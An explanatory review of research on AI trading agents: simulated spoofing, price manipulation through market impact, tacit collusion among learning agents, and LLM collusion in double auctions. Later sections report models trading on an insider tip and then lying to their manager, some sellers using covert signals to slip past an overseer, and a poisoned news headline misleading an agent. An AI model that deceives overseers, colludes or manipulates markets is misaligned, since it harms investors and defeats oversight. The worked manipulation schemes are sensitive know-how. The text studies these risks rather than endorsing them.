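The spoofer in the simulation kept a buy order for 200 units just below the best bid, in order books that otherwise held an average of 12 or 30 units on each side. Whenever the best bid changed, the spoofer cancelled its order and placed a new one. The spoof order could never trade because Wang and Wellman let the spoofer react instantly and the other traders dealt in single units, so there was always a better bid to absorb the next sale.

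Prices rose in every market with learners and did not change in the others. The rise kept growing for much of the session where most traders were learners, because each one's higher orders confirmed the others' mistaken beliefs. Where learners were a minority, the other traders partly corrected the error and the effect faded. Traders who ignored the order book gained only part of what the learners lost, and prices tracked the asset's value less closely.

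Spoofing raised the spoofer's own profit only slightly. Wang and Wellman's spoofer bought below the asset's long-run average value, waited 1,000 steps and sold above it. In the smaller market, it earned 201.8 on average without spoofing and 206.1 with it, an increase of about 2%. In the larger market, its average profit rose 9%, from 46.3 to 50.5. Most of the profit came from prices returning to their average. An agent that had to pay for its orders or risked a fine might not find spoofing worthwhile, but without those expenses it would have no reason to forgo even a 2% gain.

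When the background traders could reconsider their strategies, fewer of them used the order book. In most markets some still did, because the book remained useful despite the false orders, so the spoofer could still mislead them. Spoofing also harms the traders who stop using the book, because they give up the real information in it. The market's total gains from trading generally fell.

The spoofer followed a script, so this experiment shows that spoofing can work, but not that an agent would discover it. *Learning Unfair Trading*, by Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard (2015), used reinforcement learning, but defined the manipulative actions in advance. The agent had to learn when spoofing was worthwhile, which is easier than inventing the tactic. A misleading signal can also come from outside the order book. In *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*,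 Byrd (2025) let a reinforcement learner in a simulated market control a language model that could post to a social media feed that other traders read.

### Profiting from market impact alone

An agent may be able to manipulate a price just by buying and then selling, without an outside contract or false orders. A round trip is a series of trades that ends with the same inventory it started with. In *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage* (2004), Huberman and Stanzl define price manipulation as a round trip with a positive expected profit. The trader in their model has no forecast of the price and knows only how orders move it.

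Whether an agent can profit by manipulating prices depends on how market impact grows with order size. Suppose the price is $10.00, each order executes at the price it produces, and the price change is permanent. An agent buys 100 shares nine times, raising the price by one cent each time. It pays $10.01 to $10.09 per share, an average of $10.05, and then sells all 900 shares in one order.

| How impact grows with order size | Effect of selling 900 shares | Sale price | Result |
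|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to size | −9 cents | $10.00 | $45 loss |
| With the square root of size | −3 cents | $10.06 | $9 profit |

Under the square-root rule, an order nine times as large moves the price only three times as far. The agent buys in many small orders and sells in one large order, so its purchases raise the price more than its sale lowers it. The price ends six cents higher than it started, although nobody has learned anything about the company.

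Under the proportional rule, no schedule can work. If each share traded moves the price by θ, and the orders q₁, q₂ and so on add up to zero (with sales counted as negative), then the cost of the round trip is

θ × [q₁·q₁ + q₂·(q₁ + q₂) + q₃·(q₁ + q₂ + q₃) + …] = (θ/2) × (q₁² + q₂² + q₃² + …)

The right-hand side is positive for any orders, so every round trip loses money. In the example, θ is $0.0001 and the squares add up to 900,000, which gives the $45 loss.

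Huberman and Stanzl prove that if price impact is permanent and does not change over time, only impact proportional to trade size rules out quasi-arbitrage, their term for a series of round trips whose expected profit and Sharpe ratio both grow without limit. An agent that maximises either one would have no reason to stop making these trades. Temporary impact, which disappears after the trade, can be nonlinear without allowing quasi-arbitrage. Gatheral (2010) later explored the question for continuous trading.

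Measurements of real markets usually find that large orders move the price less than in proportion to their size. If these findings are correct, traders can profit without any information. Huberman and Stanzl point out that the studies may instead have mistaken temporary price impact for permanent impact or wrongly assumed that impact stays the same over time. This explanation is more plausible, since a reliable profit that requires no information should attract enough traders to eliminate it. But real markets may still occasionally offer such profits, or a firm's simulator may offer them by mistake. An agent trained in a faulty simulator would learn to manipulate simulated prices and might then try the same trades in a real market.

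#### Can a learning agent find these trades?

Even where a profitable round trip exists, an agent has to find it in noisy data. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) tested whether an agent could do this in *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* They simulated a market in which buying or selling v units permanently moves the price by θ × v^δ and adds a temporary cost of κ × v². They set δ to 0.1, an extreme value at which an order for 15 units permanently moves the price only about 1.3 times as far as an order for one. The agent had 21 steps and had to finish with no inventory.

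The learning agent's only inputs were its inventory, the time and the current price, and it trained on 500 simulated sessions. At first it alternated between buying and selling. By the end of training, it bought steadily for 20 steps and sold everything at the last one, a pattern known as pump and dump.

Its rival was a conventional optimiser that knew the correct formula but not the values of θ, δ and κ, which it had to estimate from 500 or 5,000 ordinary purchases. Tsaknaki and colleagues also calculated what two strategies could earn with the true values. One used a numerical optimiser, and the other was the best schedule that buys at one constant speed and then sells at another. They tested each method in 1,000 new sessions at three levels of volatility:

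| Method | High volatility | Medium volatility | Low volatility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimiser with true values | 48 | 25 | 23 |
| Two-speed schedule with true values | 32 | 14 | 13 |
| Optimiser with estimates from 500 orders | −5,942 | −2,562 | −1,071 |
| Optimiser with estimates from 5,000 orders | −4,082 | 1 | 13 |
| Reinforcement learning, 500 sessions | 11 | 5 | 5 |

The figures are average profits per round trip, in units of 0.0001. With little data, the conventional optimiser lost far more than a perfectly informed one could earn. Its estimates were very poor. From 500 orders at high volatility, it estimated δ at 0.99, almost proportional, with a standard error of 1.88. Overestimating δ should make the optimiser more cautious, so the largest losses probably come from errors in κ. The estimate of κ had a standard error more than five times the true value, and an optimiser that estimates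 trading costs at close to zero will trade far too much.

The learning agent avoided these losses because it never estimated the formula. At medium volatility, the fully informed optimiser earned five times as much on average, but only the learning agent's profit was statistically significant at the 5% level, because its results varied much less from session to session. At low volatility, the optimiser with 5,000 orders overtook it.

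Tsaknaki and colleagues conclude that learning algorithms can discover manipulation from small amounts of data, but their results support a weaker conclusion. No method made a statistically significant profit in the high volatility setting, which is the realistic one, based on Microsoft's shares in April 2018. Volatility in the other two settings was less than a fifth and about an eighth of that level. At realistic volatility, even the fully informed optimiser would have needed more than 10,000 round trips before its profit could be distinguished from chance.

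The experiment's design also determined part of the agent's strategy. The reward at each step was the price times the amount bought, minus a cost, so it favoured buying from the start, and the simulator imposed the final sale. These two features alone would lead an agent to buy first and sell at the end. When the researchers reversed the sign of the first term in the reward, the agent sold first. The agent mainly had to work out how much to trade, and it learned to place smaller orders as training went on.

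Tsaknaki and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that gives clearer evidence that an algorithm can discover manipulation. In 2020 Takanobu Mizuta used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly keeps and varies the strategies that score best, in an artificial market that contained trend-followers. The algorithm found a pump-and-dump strategy that profited from the trend-followers' reactions.

Both experiments had a single learner. *Deep Learning to Trade* (2025) found that when many AI traders learn in the same market, each one's trial orders add noise to the prices the others learn from, so they all learn less well. A lone agent in a low-noise simulator may therefore discover manipulation more easily than it would among competitors. However, several agents can also learn to jointly keep prices away from competitive levels.

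### An agent that gains from instability

Price impact that is proportional to order size prevents manipulation only by agents that rely on their own orders to move the price. In Huberman and Stanzl's model, other traders' orders are random and do not depend on what the manipulator does. If other traders react to a price change, an agent can profit from their reactions even when its own impact is proportional.

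Hall's 2024 speech on financial stability describes an extreme version of this possibility, a hypothetical neural network called "Flo" that trades by predicting what other market participants will do. Some of the behaviour Flo would need already exists. High-frequency algorithms send small orders to see how others respond, and some first trade against a large institution's orders, then switch to trading in the same direction once they detect that more are coming.

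Hall observes that sudden changes in supply and demand hurt a trader who relies on an asset's fair value but can be profitable for Flo. If Flo earns more when such changes happen, its training will favour any action that makes them larger or more likely. Flo could eventually learn that unstable markets offer the biggest profits, and so push prices further in the direction a shock has already moved them.

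Suppose a fund must sell its shares if the price falls to $9.50, and every 10,000 shares Flo trades move the price by ten cents. On a normal day the price is $10.00. Flo sells 10,000 borrowed shares at an average of $9.95, which pushes the price to $9.90. That is still above $9.50, so the fund doesn't sell. Flo buys the shares back at the same average price and loses a small amount on fees.

Then bad news lowers the price to $9.60. Flo sells the same 10,000 shares at an average of $9.55, and the price reaches $9.50. The fund has to sell, which drives the price down to $9.00. Flo buys back at an average of $9.05 and makes $5,000, less fees. The news alone would have cost the fund's investors 40 cents a share, but Flo's sale led to a fall of a dollar.

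An agent that had learned this strategy would not manipulate prices on ordinary days, because it would gain nothing by doing so. Hall makes the same point about Flo, whose incentive might stay hidden until a shock arrived. A firm that tested such an agent only in calm conditions would find nothing wrong with it.

To behave like this, a real agent would need to train in a market where other traders respond to its orders. It would also need enough experience of shocks, which are rare, or a simulator that reproduced them well. Finally, it would have to be large enough to set off the fund's sale, or happen to trade when the price was already close to the trigger.

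Hall acknowledges that human traders can face the same incentive, and rules against market abuse exist partly for that reason. Those rules have mostly dealt with people who acted knowingly, and much of the law depends on proving intent. People have manipulated benchmarks in real markets, and prosecutors have charged people with spoofing, but the evidence that software can learn to manipulate prices from a profit goal comes from simulated markets. Flo has even less support, because Hall argues for it by reasoning alone, without an experiment.

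## How separate agents come to collude

When traders share the same information, each one's purchases raise the price the others pay, so all of them would earn more if they all bought less. Economists call it tacit collusion when competitors earn more than competitive profits without any agreement or communication. Regulators have usually assumed that people can't sustain this without communicating, because each trader gains by buying more while the others hold back. In simulated markets, however, agents that seek only their own profit have reached the same result by trial and error.

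The main experiment is in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (Dou, Goldstein and Ji, 2025). It extends Kyle's 1985 model, in which an informed trader hides its orders among those of noise traders.

### A market in which restraint pays

In each period, the traders deal in a new asset that expires at the end of the period, much like an option on its last day. Two learning agents act as speculators and learn the asset's true value before they trade. A noise trader places a random order. Another group of investors looks only at the price, buying when it is below the asset's long-run average value and selling when it is above. Dou and colleagues use this group to represent retail investors who trade on price charts, and pension funds that hold such contracts as insurance. A market maker sees the combined order of the speculators and the noise trader but can't tell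 whose orders are whose, and sets a price that keeps both its inventory and its pricing errors small.

In the main version of this market, the investors who ignore information are numerous, and the price moves almost in proportion to the combined order. Suppose the asset is worth $10.00 on average, both agents find out that this one is worth $10.12, and every 100 shares they buy raise the price by one cent. Leaving out the noise trader, the outcomes are:

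| | Shares bought by each agent | Price | Profit of each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compete | 400 and 400 | $10.08 | $16 and $16 |
| Both hold back | 300 and 300 | $10.06 | $18 and $18 |
| One cheats | 450 and 300 | $10.075 | $20.25 and $13.50 |

When both agents buy 400 shares, neither can earn more by changing its own order. This is the competitive benchmark, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. If the agents acted as a cartel and chose their orders together, each would buy 300. That outcome isn't stable by itself, because an agent whose rival buys 300 does best by buying 450.

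Dou and colleagues place the agents' measured profits between these two benchmarks:

collusion index = (measured profit − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

In the example, an average profit of $17.50 would score 0.75. The cartel earns only an eighth more than the competitors, so even a high score means a modest rise in profit.

### How the agents learn

The agents use Q-learning and store its estimates in a table, with one entry for each action in each situation. An action here is one of 15 order sizes. A situation consists of the asset's value now, its value in the last period and the last price, which makes 46,500 entries in all. After each trade, the agent updates the entry for the action it has just taken:

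new Q(s, x) = (1 − α) · old Q(s, x) + α · [profit + ρ · highest Q(s′)]

Here s is the situation, x is the order and s′ is the situation that follows. The number α sets how quickly new experience replaces old, and ρ sets how much the agent values the future. Dou and colleagues mostly set α to 0.01 and ρ to 0.95. With these values, an entry of 320 becomes 320.02 after a trade that earns 18 and leads to a situation whose highest entry is also 320.

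The agent usually picks the order with the highest entry. Sometimes it picks one at random, but less often as training goes on. The rule doesn't refer to the other agent. Neither agent can send a message or see the other's orders, and each agent's reward is its own profit.

Dou and colleagues ran 1,000 separate sessions for each setting, continuing each until no agent had changed its strategy for a million periods. When the noise trader's orders were small, the index averaged about 0.75 and the agents earned about 10% more than competitive profits. As noise increased, the index fell and then rose again. Profits were about the same when noise was 1,000 times as large, but lower in between. The original paper still classifies the middle of the range as collusive, whereas Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, a paper for the European Central Bank's 2026 forum, classifies only the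 low-noise and high-noise ends as collusive.

### Low noise: cheating sets off punishment

When there is little noise, the price shows how hard the agents have traded. The agents learn to trade cautiously after a modest price move and aggressively after an unusually large one. In the example, an agent that cheats gains $2.25, but it causes a large price move, after which both agents trade aggressively. If both then buy 400 shares, each earns $2 less than if both had held back. With ρ at 0.95, one such period costs the cheating agent $1.90 and two cost it about $3.70, so cheating loses money if the punishment lasts for two periods.

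Green and Porter described this kind of price-trigger strategy for rational firms in 1984. A Q-learning agent does not reason about its rival, but Dou and colleagues explain how it could arrive at the same strategy. Early in training, both agents order at random, and large orders earn more on average against a random rival. As random orders become rarer, both agents therefore trade aggressively, and the market settles at the competitive outcome, with large price moves and low profits.

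Occasionally both agents happen to place small orders, and a modest price move follows. At first they respond by trading aggressively, which returns them to low profits. Each time this happens, the entry for trading aggressively after a modest move falls. The entries for small orders after a modest move barely change, because the agents seldom place small orders, so these entries eventually become the highest. Both agents then place small orders after modest moves and earn more, which raises those entries further. After a large move, aggressive trading still has the highest entry, so the agents continue to trade aggressively, which acts as the punishment.

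The explanation is informal, but Dou and colleagues tested it on trained agents. They forced one agent to trade more aggressively for a single period. That agent earned more and its rival earned less. In the next period, both agents traded aggressively and earned less than usual. The effect was much weaker one period after that.

They also moved the price with an artificial noise order. A shock equal to 0.25% of an agent's usual order had no effect, while shocks of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15% all set off about the same amount of aggressive trading, as a threshold would produce. With a threshold, bad luck can also start a punishment when nobody has cheated, so the arrangement earns less as noise grows. When they removed the last price from the agents' inputs, the index dropped to zero.

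The index was higher when agents valued the future more, and it fell as the number of agents rose from four to nine. The theory of price-trigger strategies predicts both results.

### High noise: bad luck that nobody corrects

When the noise trader's orders are large, a trader can infer little from the price about what its rival did. Dou and colleagues prove that even fully rational traders could not sustain a price-trigger strategy under these conditions. Their agents still held back from trading aggressively, because of a flaw in how they learn from bad luck.

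Suppose, ignoring future rewards, that a cautious order earns 10 on average and an aggressive one earns 11, and that the agent's table contains exactly these values. The agent places an aggressive order just as a large noise order moves the price against it, and loses 100. With α at 0.01, the entry for the aggressive order falls to 0.99 × 11 − 0.01 × 100 = 9.89. This is below 10, so the agent switches to the cautious order. Further aggressive orders would soon correct the entry, but the agent no longer places them.

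Equally good luck would have raised the entry to 12.11. The agent would then have kept placing the aggressive order, and ordinary results would have brought the entry back down to 11. But the agent corrects an entry lowered by bad luck only through random trials, which become rare. Noise affects the profit on large orders most, so the agent abandons those orders.

Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning, or "artificial stupidity", as opposed to the "artificial intelligence" of the price-trigger strategy. When they forced one agent to trade aggressively in the noisy market, its profit rose and its rival's fell, but the rival did not react. How much the agents valued the future made almost no difference, but the learning rate α mattered. With the smallest α they tried, which averages luck over many more trades, the index dropped to between 0.1 and 0.2. Adding more agents raised the index,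 although the paper's theory predicts a fall.

Over-pruning also occurred at every noise level when few investors ignored information. Informed traders in such a market must hide their orders among the noise, so the price reveals little about any one of them.

Brown (2025) objects in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* that collusion means having a secret agreement, so traders cannot collude without agreement or intent. Dou and colleagues define collusion by behaviour, saying that agents collude if they earn more than competitive profits and each could temporarily gain by trading in a way that costs the others money.

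At low noise, Brown's objection is mostly about the word "collusion", since each agent's restraint depends on how the other would respond. Whether the law requires an agreement is a separate question. The objection is stronger at high noise, where neither agent responds to the other and both are making the same mistake. A better learning rule could correct that mistake but would not necessarily stop agents from punishing each other, so anyone who wants to prevent these profits needs to know which behavior is causing them.

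### Who pays

Whatever its cause, restraint makes prices less accurate. In the example, competing agents move the price eight of the twelve cents towards the asset's value, while a cartel moves it only six. Dou and colleagues measure price informativeness by the variance of informed orders relative to that of noise orders. A perfect cartel's orders are three-quarters as large as competing agents' orders, so its prices are 9/16 as informative by this measure. Liquidity, measured by how little a noise trader's order changes the market maker's inventory, also falls.

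At low noise, the two agents together earned about 108 per period in the simulation's units, nearly all from the investors who ignore information. Collusion accounts for only about 10 of the 108, and competing speculators would have earned the rest. With noise 1,000 times as large, those investors lost 88 per period and the noise trader lost 20.

### Long training and simple algorithms

The agents took between about 20 million and 50 billion periods to settle, depending on the settings. At one trade per second for six and a half hours a day, that is more than three years at the least and roughly 8,500 years at the most. Hao Yang, in slides that discuss the paper under the same title, asks whether anyone would train trading agents for that long, and whether a market would stay the same long enough to supply the data. A firm could train its agent in a simulator, but the agent would then learn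 to cooperate with simulated rivals, which might behave quite differently from real ones.

The algorithm is also very basic. Dou and colleagues defend the choice by showing that collusion at low noise survived when the two agents had different values of α, and became stronger when the agents had more information about the past. When the agents could choose their own α, they settled on high values, which make learning cruder, even though either agent could have earned more by switching alone.

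That last result might not hold when firms compete, because people choose the algorithms. In the noisy market, an agent with a low α earned more when its rival's α was high. A firm that tested algorithms against its competitors' would notice this and switch to one with a lower α.

*Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026) also reports that over-pruning disappears when agents update the entries for orders they did not place, using what those orders would have earned. This requires a good estimate of how the price would have responded to those orders. Yang lists other studies in which Q-learning agents were too cautious, including one where market makers failed to undercut each other. The bias therefore occurs outside this simulated market, though it may well be limited to this kind of algorithm.

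### Agents that plan a bubble

The agents described so far react to past results. In a follow-up, summarised in Dou's *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (2026), the same three researchers give them a planning module that predicts how an order placed now will change the market later. The simulated market now includes trend-followers, who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall, and arbitrageurs, who bet against mispricing with limited means. As Aldridge notes, De Long, Shleifer and colleagues had already shown that rational speculators may amplify trend-followers' trades instead of opposing them.

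Suppose good news raises a share's value from $10.00 to $10.30, and every 200 shares traded move the price by ten cents. Two planning agents together buy 600 shares, taking the price to $10.30, and then 200 more, taking it to $10.40. Trend-followers see the rise and buy 600 shares, pushing the price to $10.70. The agents sell all 800 of their shares at an average of $10.50, and the price returns to $10.30. The agents make $240, and the trend-followers pay $150 more than their shares are worth.

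A scheme like this is harder to sustain than simple restraint. Once the price is at $10.70, each agent earns more by selling before the other. If each holds 400 shares, the first to sell gets an average of $10.60 per share and the second gets $10.40, a difference of $80 in total. Punishment is also weak when no large bubble forms, because an agent that failed to do its part then has little profit to lose.

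According to Dou, the agents overcame both problems without communicating, by using a more elaborate version of the price-trigger strategy. When trend-following was strong, they learned to create bubbles and sell out of them together, and they did the reverse when prices were falling. Goldstein reports that this made prices more volatile and fragile. In Mizuta's 2020 experiment, a single algorithm had already learned to exploit trend-followers. The follow-up adds that rival agents can do this together, at least in a market built with enough trend-followers and with arbitrageurs too constrained to stop them.

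*The Invisible Handshake* (2025) models persistent overpricing as a game between the two sides of a market. The model excludes short positions on the grounds that they cancel out across the market as a whole. But short selling is the usual way to profit from a price that is too high, so the model may make overpricing look more durable than it would be in a market that allows short selling.

### Market makers that did not collude

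Not every experiment with learning agents has found collusion. Wang and colleagues simulated two market-making agents that each sought only its own profit. One made 506 when it was the only market maker. When the other joined, they made 193 and 275, a total of 467, and the average spread narrowed from 4.96 to 4.62. The two agents quoted different prices and built up different inventories, and Wang and colleagues found no evidence of collusion. They suggest that this is because the market price in their simulation is set by a random process that the agents cannot influence.

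In any case, the design made it nearly impossible for the agents to punish each other. They could not see each other's quotes. The newcomer also trained against a rival whose strategy was already fixed, so neither could learn how the other would respond to a change in its own behaviour.

One of the results resembles a cartel. Two copies of the newcomer made a combined profit of 442, compared with 437 for one copy alone, and adding the second copy did not narrow the spread. The copies had not been trained together, so each probably kept to the quotes it had already learned. Profits and spreads alone can't show whether agents are colluding, either in this study or in those that report collusion.

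### Language models that can talk to each other

Language-model agents can coordinate in words. In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), language models played five sellers and five buyers of metal. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer. In each of 30 rounds, every agent could name one price. The market then matched the highest bids with the lowest offers and priced each trade at the midpoint between the two.

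The sellers all ran on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and had instructions to maximize profit. In some sessions they could send each other a message every round. Some of these sessions had an overseer that read the messages. In others, a note from the chief executive threatened to decommission any seller that failed to keep healthy margins.

| Condition | Average trade price | Sellers' total profit |
|---|---|---|
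| No messages | $87.71 | $613 |
| Messages | $90.52 | $451 |
| Messages and overseer | $86.24 | $365 |
| Messages and urgent note | $96.26 | $378 |
| Messages, overseer and urgent note | $96.16 | $450 |

With messages, sellers asked for higher prices, and another language model rated their written plans as showing more coordination. But the higher prices lost them sales. The averages imply roughly 43 trades with messages and 80 without, out of a possible 150. Total profit was lower with messages, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

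The overseer reduced coordination. When it detected blatant collusion, it limited the sellers to five-character messages, though some kept signalling with a "~" to hold prices or an arrow to lower them. But when the sellers had the chief executive's note, prices stayed near $96 with or without an overseer.

Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price. But with equal numbers of buyers and sellers, any price between $80 and $100 would let everyone trade, so a price of $90.52 is weak evidence of collusion. Prices near $96 are more striking, but the note was practically a request for them, and a seller could comply without coordinating with anyone.

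#### Testing for punishment

Tran and Yu avoid this difficulty by testing for punishment directly. They copy a running market, force one agent in the copy to cheat for one period, and compare its rival's next move in the copy with the rival's move in the original. They first applied the test to Q-learning agents in a standard game where two firms set prices. The rival responded with a price cut 1.3 times as large as the cheating agent's, and cheating lost money.

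In a plain Kyle market, the rival did not react to cheating at ordinary noise and reacted only weakly at low noise, and cheating was profitable in both cases. This is consistent with Dou and colleagues' theory that price-trigger strategies need many investors who ignore information, since the plain Kyle market has none.

Language models that received only a prompt did not collude as traders. None of them punished a cheat unless told to, and they earned competitive profits or less. Models without step-by-step reasoning hardly changed their orders when the volume of noise trading changed, which made some of them look collusive. On an index of order size, where 0 is competitive and 1 is a cartel, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B therefore scored −5.10 in a thin market and 1.37 in a deep one. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, using reasoning, scored close to zero in both. When Qwen3-8B traders could send messages, about four-fifths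 of these proposed acting together, but no trader threatened or punished a cheat.

Tran and Yu also trained small models by reinforcement learning. One model, which traded against copies of itself, learned to set its order size equal to the asset value stated in its prompt. In one market, this happened to earn 15% more than competitive profits, about as much as a cartel would earn, but the model placed the same orders when it had no rival.

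In the pricing game, a model trained against a rival that copied its last price learned to keep prices high, while a model trained against a rival that frequently undercut it learned to match the cuts. When copies of either model played each other, they earned about one and a half times the competitive profit. Only the models trained against the undercutting rival responded to a price cut, and a 10% cut then lost money for the firm that made it in just four of nine training runs. No language model discovered on its own the price war that would have deterred the undercutting rival.

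GPT-5.2 was the only prompted model that punished price cuts convincingly, and it reached cartel-like prices in two of eight sessions. These results make tacit collusion between language-model traders look less likely than their messages suggest. They don't rule it out, because Tran and Yu trained only small models and tested cheating that lasted one period. An agent might punish only a rival that cheats for longer.

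### From simulations to real markets

People may behave differently in a laboratory experiment than in ordinary life. Goldstein argues that this is unlikely to be a problem with AI agents, because they do not distinguish between the two settings, and concludes that the results are quite credible for real markets.

A Q-learning agent won't behave better because a researcher is watching, and the same program with the same table and inputs will place the same order anywhere. But a real market would supply different inputs because it has more participants, changing conditions and rivals with different software. The simulations also show that noise, the learning rate and the mix of investors determine whether and how agents collude.

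The argument is even weaker for language models. Tran and Yu found that rewording a prompt changed how much the models traded, and that quoting prices in a different currency unit changed how competitive most of them looked.

Data from real markets can't yet settle the matter. Goldstein acknowledges that researchers don't know which traders use which algorithms, so they can't compare markets where learning agents trade with each other to markets where they don't. Reinforcement learning is in use on at least one exchange, Nasdaq, where US regulators have approved an order type based on it. Dou and colleagues quote Gary Gensler, then chair of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, as saying that high-frequency trading machines already show cooperative behaviour without human input, but they give no data to support this.

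The closest field evidence comes from outside finance. Dou and colleagues cite work by Assad and co-authors on German petrol stations as evidence that pricing algorithms can lead to collusion. Petrol stations post their prices, so rivals can easily see a price cut, whereas a trader has to infer a rival's orders from a noisy market price.

Dou and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chen, Peng and Zhou, which suggests that AI-driven strategies profit mainly from retail investors who trade on price charts. The simulated agents took most of their profits from similar investors, but they would also have done so if they had competed.

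## What happens when the goal is given in words

A language-model agent has to interpret its owner's words in situations the owner never thought about, and how it interprets them depends largely on its training.

### How the parts fit together

A language model only turns one text into another. To make it trade, a developer surrounds it with ordinary software that runs in a loop. Xia and colleagues divide this loop into perception, memory, reasoning, execution and feedback. If an agent acts once an hour, the software starts each hour by assembling a text containing the owner's instructions, the agent's cash and holdings, recent prices and news, and notes from earlier sessions. The model may reply with a request to use a tool, for instance to look up a company's accounts, and the software adds the result to the text. Eventually the model writes an order in a fixed format, and the software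 sends it to a broker and saves the outcome for the next hour.

An agent's trades depend on its memory and training as well as the goal in its owner's instructions. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give an invented example of memory's effect in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, a survey published in November. A tampered headline, "NVDA upgraded", reaches an agent's news feed. The agent saves the belief that NVIDIA's outlook is positive, buys 2,000 shares two days later and another 1,000 two days after that. By then, the model's input may no longer include the headline, but the saved belief is still in the agent's memory.

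Training gives models preferences that their owners did not ask for. One study in the survey found that most models favour technology stocks, large companies and bets against the trend, and that they keep their first judgements even as contrary evidence builds up. An owner who writes only "maximise returns" gets these preferences too. The preferences can also change without warning when vendors update the models they host, so the version that is trading may not be the one the firm tested.

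A numerical reward leaves less to interpretation than an instruction in words. The agent with a fixed λ cut its holding from 10,000 shares to 2,500 when the standard deviation of the price change doubled from 50 cents to $1. Suppose a language-model agent told to "be cautious" has the same forecast on a calm day and a volatile one, and holds 10,000 shares on both. Its holding implies a λ of 0.000004 on the calm day and 0.000001 on the volatile day, so it gave risk a quarter of the weight on the riskier day. The instruction doesn't rule this out, and the owner has no λ to look up.

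Stating the goal in words also has an advantage. If a designer leaves insider trading out of a reward formula, the formula won't penalise it. A language model is trained on a lot of text about insider trading, so it can recognise a case even if its owner never mentioned the subject. But the model may still make a trade that it recognises as illegal.

### The insider tip

*Large language models can strategically deceive their users when put under pressure*, a 2023 paper by Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn, describes a test of OpenAI's GPT-4 as an automated trading agent. The model managed a portfolio for a fictional firm and was under pressure to perform. A colleague sent it a tip about a merger that was not yet public. The model could trade on the tip, and later had to report to its manager. Nobody told it to use the tip or to lie about it.

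Ren and colleagues recount that GPT-4 traded on the tip in most runs and usually hid the real reason from Amy. The three researchers also varied the instructions, from encouraging profit to strongly discouraging illegal trades. The strongest prohibition reduced illegal trades to nearly zero but did not eliminate them.

GPT-4 is long out of date, but *When Agents Collude* (Onyame, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the scenario and ran it on seven models from the Llama, Gemma and DeepSeek families, released between 2024 and early 2025. Each model read a fixed transcript containing public advice to hold the shares and a private tip about a merger. The tests of agents working alone covered four sets of instructions and five kinds of pressure, with 100 runs of each combination per model, or 14,000 runs in total.

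These agents made the illegal trade in 35.4% of runs. Of those that did, 90.8% then concealed or misrepresented the tip in their report, and 96.5% of the agents that filed a false report stuck to it when the manager asked them directly. Agents made the trade more often when they expected detection to be unlikely (45.4% of runs) than when they expected it to be likely (22.1%).

Onyame and colleagues also tested teams of three agents, in which one gathered information, another recommended a strategy and the last one decided and reported. The instructions had the following effects under the most severe pressure, a threat that the researchers call existential:

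| Instructions | Single agent: illegal trade | Single agent: illegal trade and false report | Team: illegal trade | Team: illegal trade and false report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical | 10% | 9% | 91% | 80% |
| Neutral | 32% | 29% | 97% | 88% |
| Profit-maximising | 46% | 42% | 98% | 92% |
| Ruthless | 77% | 70% | 96% | 88% |

For single agents, the rate of illegal trading varied almost eightfold depending on the instructions. But whichever instructions they had, about nine in ten of the agents that traded illegally also filed a false report. A firm that gave its agent the ethical instructions and relied on the agent's own reports would have had far fewer illegal trades, but would have missed most of those that remained.

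Onyame and colleagues conclude from their alarming figures for teams that coordination amplifies deception, but their design allows another explanation. The first agent's role was to pass on relevant public and private signals, so the last agent received the tip as part of another agent's normal work. The single agent had no such role. The experiment therefore can't show whether the extra illegal trades came from teamwork or from the job description. Either explanation should worry a firm that divides its trading among several models, since it would also have to write job descriptions for them.

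Another result shows that training sets part of the goal. The researchers trained the models further on general examples of honesty, none involving trading, and kept the trading instructions the same. The share of runs with illegal trades fell from 35% to 24% for single agents and from 68% to 37% for teams.

An automated judge classified the runs, and a human who checked 700 of them agreed with it every time, so the labels are probably sound. The age and size of the models are a bigger limitation, because the rates for the strongest commercial models of late 2026 could be very different.

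### Whether the model pursues the goal it reads

The false report to a manager looks like an attempt to protect profit. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that the original experiment doesn't show that GPT-4 had a deceptive aim of its own, because the prompt supplied its role and objective. This matters little to a trading firm, because any trading agent gets its goal from somebody else, and the firm needs to know whether the model pursues the goal in its instructions.

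Shkolnikov tested this on two models from 2026, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In a version of the same scenario, Alpha had already traded on the tip, and the prompt asked whether Alpha had received non-public information before the announcement. Shkolnikov measured how strongly each model favoured the false answer over the true one before it picked either, rather than counting lies.

Some prompts gave the agent the objective of maximising quarterly returns. When hiding the tip would preserve the gains from the trade, this objective raised the preference for hiding it by 12 percentage points in Gemma and 9 in Qwen. In other versions, hiding the tip would forfeit the gains, so an agent that maximised returns should have become more honest. The objective still raised the preference for hiding it, by 3 points in Gemma and 4 in Qwen.

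The sentence about returns may have made the models imitate a kind of trader who keeps quiet about tips, or the models may have misunderstood which answer would pay. Shkolnikov treats the comparison as exploratory because checks on whether the models had represented the payoffs correctly fell below the standard set for them. Under either interpretation, the stated goal did not work like an objective function, whose effect would have reversed when the payoff reversed.

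Whether Amy already knew about the tip made a clearer difference. When she didn't, the preference for hiding it was 33 points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen, even though hiding it brought no financial gain. These figures are averages, and the difference depended strongly on how the question was phrased. It was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen when the phrasing was positive, but only 8 and 1 when it was negative.

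The models responded most to specific directions. Some prompts gave the model an objective and a reason to hide the tip, namely that compliance staff would reverse the trade if the report named a non-public source. Others also told the model to present the trade as the result of public analysis, which raised the preference for hiding the tip by another 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. An owner who wants honest reports would probably do better to say exactly what a report must disclose than to ask for integrity, although Shkolnikov tested only instructions to conceal.

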